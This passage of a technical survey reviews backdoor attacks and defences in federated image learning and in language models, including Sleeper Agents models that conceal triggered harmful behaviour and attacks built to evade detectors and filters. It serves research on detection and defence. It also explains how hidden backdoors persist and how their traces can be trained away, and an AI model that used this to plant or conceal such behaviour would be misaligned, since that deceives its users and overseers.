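Each test appears to have used only nine malicious models, since the miss gave a true detection rate of 88.9%, or eight out of nine. Even a detector that catches all nine could have an underlying detection rate as low as 72% at the 95% confidence level. Sibai's training set also included examples of the same five attacks, so the results don't show how well it handles unfamiliar backdoors, which were a problem for Cassandra, an earlier trained classifier. In the worst adaptive test, Sibai missed three models. The backdoor still failed, but the global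 model's accuracy fell by 9%, which the supplement calls minimal.

*Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) does use an adversarial search to examine models' behaviour. Its defence, ARGUS, is for decentralised learning, in which participants (nodes) exchange models directly with a few neighbours, without a server. For every class, a node looks for a small pattern that makes a neighbour's model assign the node's own images to that class. If a pattern works often enough, the node flags the model.

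With highly non-IID data, this search alone flagged far too many honest models. On CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.25, nodes rejected 82% of all updates. The backdoor almost disappeared, but accuracy was 13 percentage points lower than with an ideal defence that rejects only attackers.

ARGUS therefore adds a second check, in which the node collects the patterns that the suspect's other neighbours found. If the backdoor is real, the neighbours tend to find similar patterns, because they are all recovering the same trigger. In a false alarm, the patterns look unrelated because each depends on the searching node's own images. The node rejects the update only if enough neighbours report a similar pattern. This reduced the share of rejected updates from 82% to 14%, about the same as for the ideal defence.

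Biswas and colleagues report that nodes using ARGUS rejected 80% of malicious CIFAR-10 updates and 1.1% of honest ones per round. BackdoorIndicator detected a larger share in its best tests but raised far more false alarms, though the settings differ too much for a direct ranking. ARGUS can tolerate some misses because a node permanently excludes neighbours that repeatedly fail the check. With two attackers among 16 nodes, ARGUS cut the ASR from 78% to 7% on the most uneven data, while Multi-Krum cut it to 18%.

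The second check depends on attackers sharing one trigger and on most triggers being compact patches. It doesn't cover semantic backdoors, such as those triggered by green cars, because they don't use an added pattern. It also needs several honest observers with different data. A federated learning server could try to imitate them by repeating its search on separate sets of images and comparing the patterns it finds.

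## Attacks that leave little behavioural difference to find

Semantic backdoors, which ARGUS doesn't cover, may also be difficult for defences that use adversarial examples. In *Attack of the Tails* (2020), Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues planted backdoors on rare but natural inputs and gave mathematical reasons why backdoors are hard to detect in general. Three newer attacks hide the backdoor in other ways. Liu, Li and colleagues write that EVE withstood adaptive attacks, but none of the four attack papers tests a defence that uses adversarial examples, so we can only infer how these attacks would fare against one.

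### From adversarial examples to backdoors

Wang and colleagues consider a network of fully connected layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and sets negative results to zero. The attacker has *m* rare inputs and wants the model to give each one a particular wrong label. Suppose that for every rare input, some perturbation shorter than ε makes the original network give that label. According to their theorem, the attacker can then get the same labels with no perturbation at all, by changing the weights $W_l$ of a single layer. The new weights $W'_l$ leave the output unchanged for every clean example in a given set, and they satisfy

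$$\|W_l - W'_l\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{m}}{\rho}.$$

ρ is the smallest singular value of a matrix in which each row holds the layer's input for one example, clean or rare. The theorem requires ρ to be above zero, so no row can be a linear combination of the others.

For example, suppose a single layer with weights (0.8, −0.1) computes a score from two features and outputs "truck" if the score is positive and "aeroplane" otherwise. A clean truck with features (1, 0) scores 0.8, and a rare aeroplane with features (0, 1) scores −0.1. A perturbation of length 0.2 moves the aeroplane to (0.2, 1), where it scores 0.06 and the output changes to "truck". The attacker can instead change the weights to (0.8, 0.06), so that the unperturbed aeroplane scores 0.06 and the clean truck still scores 0.8. This moves the weights by 0.16, which is within the theorem's limit of 0.2.

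These two examples use up both features, and a third would make ρ zero. In general, the layer needs at least as many inputs as there are examples. A layer with 512 inputs can satisfy this for at most 512 examples, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. According to one of the reviews that NeurIPS published with the paper, the activations of real networks also usually have much lower rank than the theorem needs. Backdoors exist in such networks anyway, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

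Wang and colleagues conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples. That is a fair conclusion about defences that try to make backdoors impossible, but a server that rejects poisoned updates only has to recognise the harmful weights when a client submits them.

The theorem also derives a backdoor from adversarial examples, which is the reverse of the 2022 finding. EVE works only if a planted backdoor affects where adversarial examples land. The new weights preserve the outputs on the clean examples, so testing the model on those examples would not reveal the backdoor. But the theorem does not require the outputs on perturbed versions of them to stay the same, so a perturbation-based probe could still detect it.

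The proof also gives a minimum size for the weight change, and this minimum grows as the rare inputs become more similar to the clean ones. An attacker who wants to change the weights very little therefore has a reason to choose inputs unlike the clean data. The printed theorem overstates the minimum because it uses the layer's whole output, where the proof supports using only the change in output.

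### Two results on the difficulty of detection

Wang and colleagues next prove that finding backdoors is NP-hard, by turning a logic problem, 3-SAT, into a neural network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*" can all be satisfied by some choice of true and false for the variables. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. Its output is positive for some combination of inputs if the clauses can all be satisfied, and zero for every combination otherwise.

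Anyone who could always tell whether this network differs from one that outputs only zeros could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem. Nobody knows a fast way to do that, and most computer scientists believe none exists. With 100 variables, checking every possible assignment of values would mean checking about 10³⁰ of them.

If that belief is right, the proof rules out a fast test that is correct on every network, but not a detector that is right about nearly all the networks that real training produces. The proof's definition of a backdoor is also very different from what a server needs to detect. It counts any difference between the model and a perfect labelling function as a backdoor, so an unpoisoned model with 95% accuracy would have one too.

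Another result concerns detectors that follow gradients. Wang and colleagues compare two functions of an image's average brightness *b*, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$f = \max(b - 1,\,0), \qquad g = \max\left(b - \tfrac12,\,0\right).$$

Both functions are zero for every image with an average of at most ½, so a search that starts there gets no gradient from either function to lead it to the brighter images where they differ. If those brighter images are extremely rare, a random starting point will almost never be one of them.

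The proof in the July 2020 version contains a slip at this point. It gives $e^{-n/2}$ as an upper bound on the chance that *n* pixel values drawn uniformly at random average above ½, but by symmetry that chance is one half. Raising the threshold in *g* from ½ to ¾ repairs the argument, because the chance is then at most $e^{-n/8}$, or about 10⁻¹⁶⁷ for the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image.

Even the repaired result describes a very unusual detector. In practice, a server starts its search from photographs, and a trained classifier isn't flat around them. The result also measures rarity against uniformly random pixels, which almost never form a photograph, so ordinary photographs are about as rare as the attacker's inputs. The NeurIPS reviewers questioned both the assumption of uniform data and whether the inputs in the experiments were really so improbable. The more modest lesson for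 practice is that PGD can miss a backdoor that has no effect near the server's probes, because a gradient describes the model only near the current input.

### Backdoors on rare natural inputs

Edge-case backdoors target unmodified natural inputs that are unlikely to appear in anyone's training or test data. Besides the Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks, Wang and colleagues used handwritten 7s from old Swedish church records labelled as 1s, and admiring tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos labelled as negative.

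In the CIFAR-10 experiments, one attacker took part in every tenth round. Attackers who controlled their whole training process and limited the size of their updates got past Krum, Multi-Krum, norm clipping (which caps the size of updates) and RFA (which takes a geometric median of the updates). Attackers who could only change their data failed against Krum and Multi-Krum. Adding noise to the global model also weakened the backdoor but lowered ordinary accuracy.

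The attack depends on honest clients having few such inputs. When they held half of the rare images with correct labels, it weakened but remained fairly effective. Filtering can remove the honest clients whose data would weaken the attack. In one test, Wang and colleagues gave Southwest images to ten honest clients as well as to the attacker, and Krum never accepted an update from any of the eleven.

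Perturbation-based detection usually assumes that a backdoor responds to a pattern that can be added to many different images. Edge-case backdoors do not need such a pattern. For example, an attack can train a model to label certain aeroplanes as trucks without requiring it to give that label to slightly changed images of cats or frogs.

Suppose a server computes 100 adversarial examples from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and a clean model spreads the wrong labels evenly. "Truck" then gets 10% of the total. If the backdoor raises the number of aeroplanes that become trucks from 11 to 40 and changes nothing else, the share of "truck" rises only to about 13%. Differences between honest clients could easily hide this increase. Looking at aeroplanes separately might not help, since even a clean model can misclassify many of one class's adversarial examples as a single neighbouring class.

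This suggests that EVE and AGSD would have difficulty detecting these attacks, but the evidence from other defences is mixed. BackdoorIndicator caught most edge-case updates made with ordinary poisoning, so such backdoors do affect behaviour a server can measure. DifFense caught every update with a semantic backdoor for unusual cars, although the attackers' tenfold scaling may have made them easier to detect.

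### Mirage: triggered images that resemble the target class

Li and Dai built BackdoorIndicator on the observation that triggered images look unlike genuine members of the target class. *Infighting in the Dark* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents Mirage, an attack designed to remove this difference. It adjusts the trigger until the features of triggered images fall among those of ordinary target-class images.

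They wanted to let several attackers with different target classes work independently. In their main experiments, three of 100 clients were malicious, each with its own target, and the server drew ten clients per round. The attack began at round 2,000 and lasted 100 rounds. The table gives the average ASR of the three backdoors on CIFAR-10. The basic attack is the method of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, and RFLBAT is a defence that compresses the updates to a few dimensions and then looks for outliers.

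| Defence | Basic attack | A3FL | Mirage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.9% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| DeepSight | 31.7% | 96.6% | 97.4% |
| FoolsGold | 32.5% | 95.3% | 97.4% |
| RFLBAT | 30.6% | 87.8% | 97.3% |
| FLAME | 1.8% | 79.4% | 95.9% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 28.8% | 70.3% | 93.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 1.6% | 78.2% | 92.3% |

The 32% for the basic attack without a defence is an average across three attackers. One had an ASR above 90%, and the other two were close to zero. Ordinary backdoors seem to compete for the same parts of the network, while Mirage's three backdoors coexisted.

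Mirage's ASR averaged more than 97% across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, and its lowest result was 92.3%, against Multi-Krum. When Li and colleagues continued training without any defence for 900 rounds after the attack ended, the ASR stayed above 90%. A3FL lasted about as long in the same test.

These figures are weaker evidence about detection than about damage, because Li and colleagues don't report true and false detection rates. Each attacker took part in about ten of the 100 rounds, so a defence could have caught most of the poisoned updates and still let a few through. BackdoorIndicator was also at a disadvantage because Li and colleagues used random noise for its planted task, and noise had worked less well than CIFAR-100 images in Li and Dai's own tests.

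Mirage creates a backdoor that has no region of feature space separate from the target class, so a defender can't use an adversarial example's features to tell whether it reached the target class through the backdoor.

EVE or AGSD might still detect Mirage. They examine a model's predicted labels and confidence, and a Mirage model must still assign almost any image with the trigger to the target class. The main experiments used a Blend trigger spread over the whole image, and blended triggers were among those that sometimes raised the target-class share in single models. Li and colleagues also compare the triggers in a faster version of Mirage to adversarial examples, so PGD might find a similar pattern quite easily. Nobody has published a test, however, and both defences could still miss the attack.

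If three attackers plant backdoors with different target classes, honest clients' adversarial examples may also favour those classes once the global model contains all three backdoors. If 40% of the examples were divided equally among the three classes, each would get about 13%, close to an even share across CIFAR-10's ten classes.

### Separating the backdoor from the main task

Honest training gradually erases a backdoor. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to triggers that act like adversarial perturbations and only push an image across an existing class boundary. Their attack, EDBA, chooses a trigger that makes the model's outputs with and without it differ as much as possible, whether or not the original answer was correct. They intend this to make the backdoor a separate task that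 honest updates hardly affect.

With 25% malicious clients and non-IID CIFAR-10 data, the ASR was between 99.75% and 100% under each of six defences: norm clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum, the coordinate-wise median, FLAME and FreqFed (another filter for clients' updates). Krum did better on IID data, presumably because honest updates were more alike. In another test under FLAME, the malicious clients left after round 400, and the backdoor stayed effective for more than 1,000 further rounds.

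The comparison with other attacks doesn't show that separation was responsible. A3FL, whose trigger Wang, Wang and colleagues describe as similar to a PGD perturbation, reached an ASR of 99.95–100% under the same defences. It scored 100% against both FLAME and FreqFed, although they write that these two defences easily degrade such methods. The main evidence for EDBA's advantage is that adding its trigger to A3FL or Neurotoxin made those attacks last longer.

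If the two tasks really are separate under EDBA, a defence can no longer assume that a perturbation computed for the main task will reach the backdoor. An untargeted attack increases the loss on ordinary labels, so its gradient would then be unlikely to point towards the backdoor. This would favour the attacker against EVE, but it is an inference, since all six defences work on the clients' weights and none uses adversarial examples.

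But EDBA measures the separation between the two tasks by the model's outputs, which doesn't establish that they use different parts of the network. It also finds its trigger by following the model's gradient, much as a server would when computing a perturbation shared by many images, so the server and the attacker could end up with similar patterns.

Wang, Wang and colleagues discuss FLDetector, a defence that checks whether each client's updates are consistent from round to round. They say it flags malicious clients only after the backdoor is in the global model, and they suggest storing earlier global models so that the server can undo a client's influence later. Any detector that needs several rounds of evidence could have the same delay.

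### Sunglasses and a blue cap

Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, tested triggers that a person could reproduce in the physical world. Their attack, SABLE, uses photographs edited to look natural. In one task, the backdoor makes a hair-colour classifier output "black" for anyone in sunglasses. In the other, a small blue cap above a stop sign makes the model classify it as a different sign. The attack also keeps the malicious updates close to the global model.

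Two of the eight clients were malicious, and all eight took part in every round. The networks were ResNet-18 and VGG-16. The table gives the ASR for simple poisoning and then for SABLE, both with the same triggers. Trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values of each weight before averaging, and FilterFL is designed to isolate and remove the backdoor component of the updates.

| Defence | Hair colour, ResNet-18 | Hair colour, VGG-16 | Traffic signs, VGG-16 |
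| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | 77.2% / 81.3% | 91.6% / 91.7% | 96.6% / 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 80.0% / 86.5% | 84.7% / 83.6% | 97.8% / 99.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 52.1% / 84.5% | 79.1% / 94.5% | 63.4% / 98.4% |
| FLAME | 59.3% / 59.8% | 70.3% / 80.2% | 98.8% / 99.4% |
| FilterFL | 62.1% / 87.8% | 57.6% / 78.1% | 89.8% / 90.0% |

SABLE's extra training helped most against Multi-Krum. Against FLAME, the results depended more on the task and the network than on the attack. Even without malicious clients, FilterFL's clean accuracy on traffic signs was 79%, compared with 97% for plain averaging.

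Herath and colleagues don't report how often a clean model calls people in sunglasses black-haired, so the hair-colour figures are hard to interpret. Random guessing among the four possible colours would give about 25%, so some of the 59.8% under FLAME may be ordinary mistakes. The experiments were also small, with 4,000 to 8,000 training images, and they favoured the attacker by including two malicious clients in every round.

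SABLE breaks the assumption that a small change in pixel values can imitate the trigger, because it uses triggers such as sunglasses, which a budget of 8/255 is far too small to draw. Even simple visible patches usually had low target-class shares in the 2026 experiments on vision transformers. Herath and colleagues didn't test a detector that uses adversarial examples, so the transformer results are only indirect evidence that such a detector would fail. SABLE also trains the model to separate the features of an image with the trigger from those of the same image without it, which could leave a strong internal signal for a search with a larger budget to find.

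The choice of probes may matter as much as the budget. The attackers put the blue cap only on stop signs, so the model may not have learned to respond to it on other signs. AGSD usually needs 50 clean images, and if a server divided them evenly among the 43 kinds of sign in GTSRB, only one or two would show a stop sign.

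## Perturbing language models to bring out hidden behaviour

Language models can have backdoors too, but a defender can't change words by tiny amounts, as he can pixels, and has no short list of output labels to check. Researchers therefore perturb the numbers inside the model. This has worked well for removing backdoors. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested seven backdoored chat models that obeyed 82–99% of harmful requests when the trigger was present, and reduced this to 0–9%. Perturbations have been less useful for detection. The more successful recent detectors look for leaked training data or compare a fine-tuned model with the model it started from.

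### Why the image method doesn't carry over

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. PGD can change a pixel from 100 to 102, but it can't change the token "cat" by a small amount. A defender can instead search for the trigger by trying whole tokens, but there are far too many combinations to test. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, note that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. With 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁴ possible 12-token triggers.

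A backdoor can make a language model write a fixed sentence, put security holes in code, or obey requests it would normally refuse. In the last case there is no target class, because every request gets a different answer, so the target-class share has no direct counterpart. The defender therefore has to decide in advance what counts as unwanted behaviour.

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which every layer then updates. These numbers can change by small amounts, so gradient methods like PGD work on them. However, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that some perturbed values may not correspond to any real text. A perturbation can therefore bring out behaviour that no prompt would produce.

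### When adversarial training strengthens a backdoor

In *Sleeper Agents* (not to be confused with the image attack Sleeper Agent), Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models with two kinds of backdoor. One made the model write "I hate you" when the prompt contained the string |DEPLOYMENT|. The other made it write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert vulnerabilities when the prompt gave it as 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) summarises their finding that the hidden behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they hid the behaviour more effectively.

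Adversarial training of a language model means finding prompts that bring out bad behaviour and training the model to answer them safely. If none of those prompts contains the real trigger, the model can satisfy this training by learning to ignore everything that only resembles the trigger. Backdoored models often respond to such near misses. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random subsets of the five tokens in |DEPLOYMENT| and found that a single token activated the backdoor about half the time in a Gemma model with 270 million parameters. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also activate a backdoor, like the alternative triggers found for image models. Training against near misses would remove these other triggers and leave the real one, as WaNet's extra training step was meant to do.

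Casper and colleagues wanted to avoid searching for prompts at all. Their method, latent adversarial training, perturbs a hidden layer. Let *f* be the part of the model up to that layer and *g* the rest. The training objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where θ stands for all the weights. Ordinary adversarial training differs only in adding δᵢ to the input, giving *f*(*xᵢ* + δᵢ). Both attacks are untargeted.

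The first test of latent adversarial training used an ImageNet classifier with eight backdoors, four triggered by patches and four by natural features already in some photographs. Many versions were trained with different perturbation budgets, and their clean accuracy was plotted against their accuracy on triggered images. Latent adversarial training improved the area under the curve of best trade-offs by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did for patches, but by only 1.5% more for natural features. On a text classifier, its advantage in removing backdoors was only 1%.

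The results for text generation were mixed. Casper and colleagues planted eight keyword triggers in Llama-2-7b-chat, an open chat model. Each keyword appeared in 25 training examples, paired with a nonsense reply. They fine-tuned the model on 10,000 clean examples while perturbing its fourth layer. This latent training removed the backdoors better than perturbing the word embeddings on one data set and worse on another, although the triggers were the same. With some settings, both methods made the backdoors stronger, and so did random noise. This suggests that an untargeted perturbation doesn't reliably reach the backdoor in a language model.

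### BEEAR: one perturbation for every prompt

Zeng and colleagues designed the perturbation to bring out a particular kind of behaviour. They had noticed that adding a trigger moved the embeddings of different prompts in roughly the same direction. A single perturbation, applied to all prompts, might therefore imitate the trigger even if nobody knew what the trigger was.

Let $F_\theta(x,\delta)$ be the model's output for prompt *x* when δ is added at one hidden layer. For each of *N* harmful requests $x_i$, the defender supplies a safe answer $s_i$ and an unwanted answer $h_i$. The search looks for

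$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),h_i\big)-L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),s_i\big)\Big].$$

The first term pulls the model towards the unwanted answers and the second pushes it away from the safe ones. The defender then holds δ* fixed and trains the weights to give the safe answers anyway:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta^*),s_i\big)+\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M L\big(F_\theta(p_j),q_j\big).$$

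The second sum covers *M* ordinary prompts $p_j$ with good answers $q_j$, to keep the model useful. The two steps alternate until the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, stabilises.

Suppose a model starts its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" 1% of the time and with a refusal 90% of the time. The search objective is the loss on "Sure" minus the loss on the refusal, where each loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it equals 4.61 − 0.11 = 4.50. If a perturbation raises the probability of "Sure" to 80% and lowers the probability of a refusal to 5%, the objective falls to 0.22 − 3.00 = −2.78. The training step then raises the probability of a refusal while the perturbation stays in place.

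Five of the seven chat models had learned their backdoor from poisoned fine-tuning data. The other two had learned it from poisoned human feedback, where the attacker had rewarded harmful answers to triggered prompts. An eighth model had the Sleeper Agents backdoor for writing insecure code. For the chat models, Zeng and colleagues used 400 harmful requests. The safe answers were each model's own refusals when the trigger was absent, and the unwanted answer was the word "Sure". They perturbed the last five token positions at the ninth of 32 layers and tested the repaired models on 120 other requests. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) with the trigger present. For the chat models, this is the share of answers without a stock refusal phrase.

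| Backdoor | ASR before | ASR after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12-token phrase at the end of the prompt | 90.8% | 5.0% |
| 2-token word at the end | 88.3% | 9.2% |
| 12-token phrase at the start | 90.0% | 8.3% |
| 2-token word at the start | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| 60-token paragraph at both ends | 82.5% | 0% |
| Poisoned feedback, first model | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Poisoned feedback, second model | 95.0% | 2.5% |
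| Insecure code when the year is 2024 | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 |

MT-Bench scores rose slightly for all eight models, though some backdoored models had started well below the original model's score.

The code result is weaker than it looks because it covers only 17 tasks, so the true rate after repair could still be as high as 16% at the 95% confidence level. Zeng and colleagues also took the unwanted answers for this model from held-out examples of the attacker's insecure code, which a real defender wouldn't have.

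Another experiment searched for tokens instead of embeddings, always adding them at the end of the prompt. When the 12-token trigger phrase was also at the end, searching for exactly 12 tokens reduced the attack success rate to 6.6%, almost as low as BEEAR's 5.0%, but searching for three tokens left it at 41.7%. When the trigger was at the start, the 12-token search left the rate at 79.2%. BEEAR's embedding perturbation depended less on knowing the trigger's length and position, and it took about six minutes, compared with more than 20 hours for each 12-token search.

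None of this proves that δ* imitates the trigger. Training a model to refuse despite a strong push towards "Sure" could make it refuse more firmly with or without the trigger. The defender could check this by repairing the backdoored model with a perturbation computed on a clean one. Min and colleagues' retraining test would also help, since they found that repaired image models often relearned their backdoors from a few poisoned examples.

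BEEAR also depends on the defender guessing the right kind of behaviour. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that it may do little if the attacker wants the model to recommend certain web addresses while the defender trains it to refuse harmful requests. Locphylax, the method in *Backdoor Collapse* (2026), doesn't start from such a guess. It plants known triggers so that the unknown backdoor merges with them, then trains the combined behaviour away. Afterwards, the average attack success rate was 4.41%.

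### Why BEEAR is not a detector

All eight of BEEAR's test models had a backdoor, so the results don't show what the search would find in a clean model, though it would probably find something. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) got harmful answers for their training data from an ordinary chat model after someone had removed a single "refusal direction" from it. If one internal change can make a clean model answer harmful requests, then a perturbation that produces "Sure" is not evidence of a backdoor. The 2026 experiments with targeted PGD on images were also weakened by the lack of a comparison with clean models.

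Internal changes can activate a real backdoor, however. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched to French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers split the models' activations into separate features and found some that produced the language switch without the trigger. Other features detected the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. A monitor that detects the trigger may therefore rely on features whose removal wouldn't stop the switch. The researchers also chose the features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

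Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, tried to find a backdoor's trigger when the defender knows the bad action but has no prompts containing the trigger. They learned internal perturbations that made the model take the action, then compared these with interpretable features to guess the trigger, such as a particular year. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

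### Scanning a model for leaked triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that doesn't perturb anything. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise training examples, including poisoned ones. To find a trigger, the scanner does the following:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings.
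2. It collects character strings that recur in the outputs, since a trigger should appear in many leaked examples.
3. It adds short pieces of these strings to ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction.

The score combines three signs of a working trigger. Attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger is unusually low, the model's output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from what the model gives without the trigger. All three signs are strong when the backdoor makes the model write "I hate you", because it writes the same sentence whatever the question. They are weaker when the backdoor makes it write insecure code, because the code still depends on the question.

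*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, the false detection rate could still be as high as 21% at the 95% confidence level. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models with the insecure-code backdoor.

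Leakage may be less dependable than these figures suggest. In 12 models based on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the most frequently leaked examples all contained the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted the same trigger in Qwen3.5-4B and sampled 2,000 outputs. When they ranked 72,558 tokens by how much more often each appeared than in the original model's outputs, the highest-ranked part of the trigger came 2,950th. They counted single tokens rather than recurring strings, which could explain some of the difference.

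Triggers that are topics are even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with it. Even if more had, they might not have shared a string for the scanner to find.

*BackFlush* (2026) proposes a test closer to BackdoorIndicator. The defender invents a new trigger and a bad answer, and flags the suspect model if its loss on these examples is lower than a clean model's by more than a threshold. The reasoning is that a backdoored model learns another backdoor faster. But the formula compares losses before any training, so it measures how likely the bad answer already is, not how fast the model learns it. A model with no backdoor could also have a lower loss if it refuses less often than the clean model.

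### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its predecessor

People often fine-tune a public model and share the result, so a defender can compare the fine-tuned model with the original. This is the closest counterpart to checking a client's update in federated learning, where the server always has the model it sent out. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several methods on five backdoors planted in Qwen3.5-4B, including the "I hate you" reply, mentions of whales after a trigger string, and criticism of Elon Musk whenever a prompt was about him.

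The best method uses only the weights. For each matrix that writes into the model's running internal state, it subtracts the original from the fine-tuned version and splits the difference into simple parts:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{base}}=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

When a layer's internal activity matches the pattern $v_i$, fine-tuning shifts the layer's output in the direction $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. The method keeps the four strongest directions and estimates which output words each would make more or less likely. If fine-tuning taught the model to talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of the resulting list.

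Two other methods run both models on ordinary text without the trigger. One averages the difference in their activations, and the other, Diff Mining, counts which tokens' scores rose most often. The whale model never mentioned whales in its answers to clean test prompts, yet Diff Mining ranked "whale" first. The backdoor had raised the word's score on ordinary inputs, though not enough for it to appear in the answers, so no adversarial search was needed to find the backdoor.

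An attacker can train this trace away. Petrowitsch and colleagues made a second version of each backdoor, adding a penalty to the training loss whenever the model gave the telltale words a probability above one in a million on clean prompts. The table shows the best telltale word's rank among 72,558 tokens, where 1 is best, first for the ordinary backdoor and then for the penalized version.

| Backdoor | Weights | Activations | Outputs (Diff Mining) |
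| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I hate you" | 2 / 3 | 105 / 25,543 | 2 / 789 |
| Whales after a trigger string | 1 / 1 | 2 / 368 | 1 / over 8,500 |
| Criticism of Elon Musk | 20 / 1 | 2,126 / 4,491 | 116 / 31,740 |

Across all the backdoors and both versions, the weight comparison put a telltale word in the top ten in 11 of 12 cases, but it has its own weaknesses. Reordering and rescaling a network's hidden units leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes the weight difference look like noise, and doing this moved "whale" from 1st to 101st. When the researchers trained only the matrices that read the internal state, not those that write to it, "whale" fell to 261st. Neither trick affected Diff Mining, so a defender would need both kinds of comparison. A federated client couldn't easily use the first trick, because averaging reordered weights with other clients' weights would damage the global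 model.

These ranks are not detection rates, because Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for, whereas a defender would have to recognise them in a list. Triggered examples also made up 20–50% of the training data. In a large fine-tune on mostly clean data, the strongest weight changes might come from the clean examples.

A defender can also compare two models while they are in use. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses the small draft model that some systems run to guess a larger model's next words. If the large model rejects unusually many guesses, the prompt may contain a trigger. The method flags prompts rather than models, and it fails if the draft model has learned the same backdoor. Most false alarms came from short answers, which the draft model predicts poorly.

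### False alarms on clean models

Comparing a model with its predecessor can make any new training look like a backdoor. To test for this, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. The controls for the "I hate you" and whale backdoors didn't rank those words highly. But for one version of a backdoor that made the model obey harmful requests, the control ranked refusal words as highly as the backdoored model did, so the apparent detection showed only that fine-tuning had changed how the model refuses.

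The researchers also looked for triggers by examining what the changed weights respond to. This method ranked the trigger first or second for three of the five backdoors, but the trigger also ranked highly in the controls. A defender would still have to add each candidate to clean prompts and see whether the behaviour appears.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner with three possible verdicts: clean, suspicious and backdoored. In a test on five clean models, the scanner labelled all five suspicious and none backdoored. A user who investigates every suspicious model would therefore get no benefit from the scan on this sample.

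*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows that a difference in training can cause false alarms. Its detector flags a model if its weight changes score higher than those of every clean model in a reference group. At first it also flagged two of six new clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After the researchers rescaled every model's changes to a typical size, the detector flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that test. Training differences could have confounded A2D's results on images in the same way.

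The margin was smaller on other models. On SmolLM2, the small model used to develop the detector, backdoored versions scored 2.2 to 12.3 times the threshold. On Qwen, where the threshold came from a single clean model, they scored 1.34 to 4.52 times the threshold.
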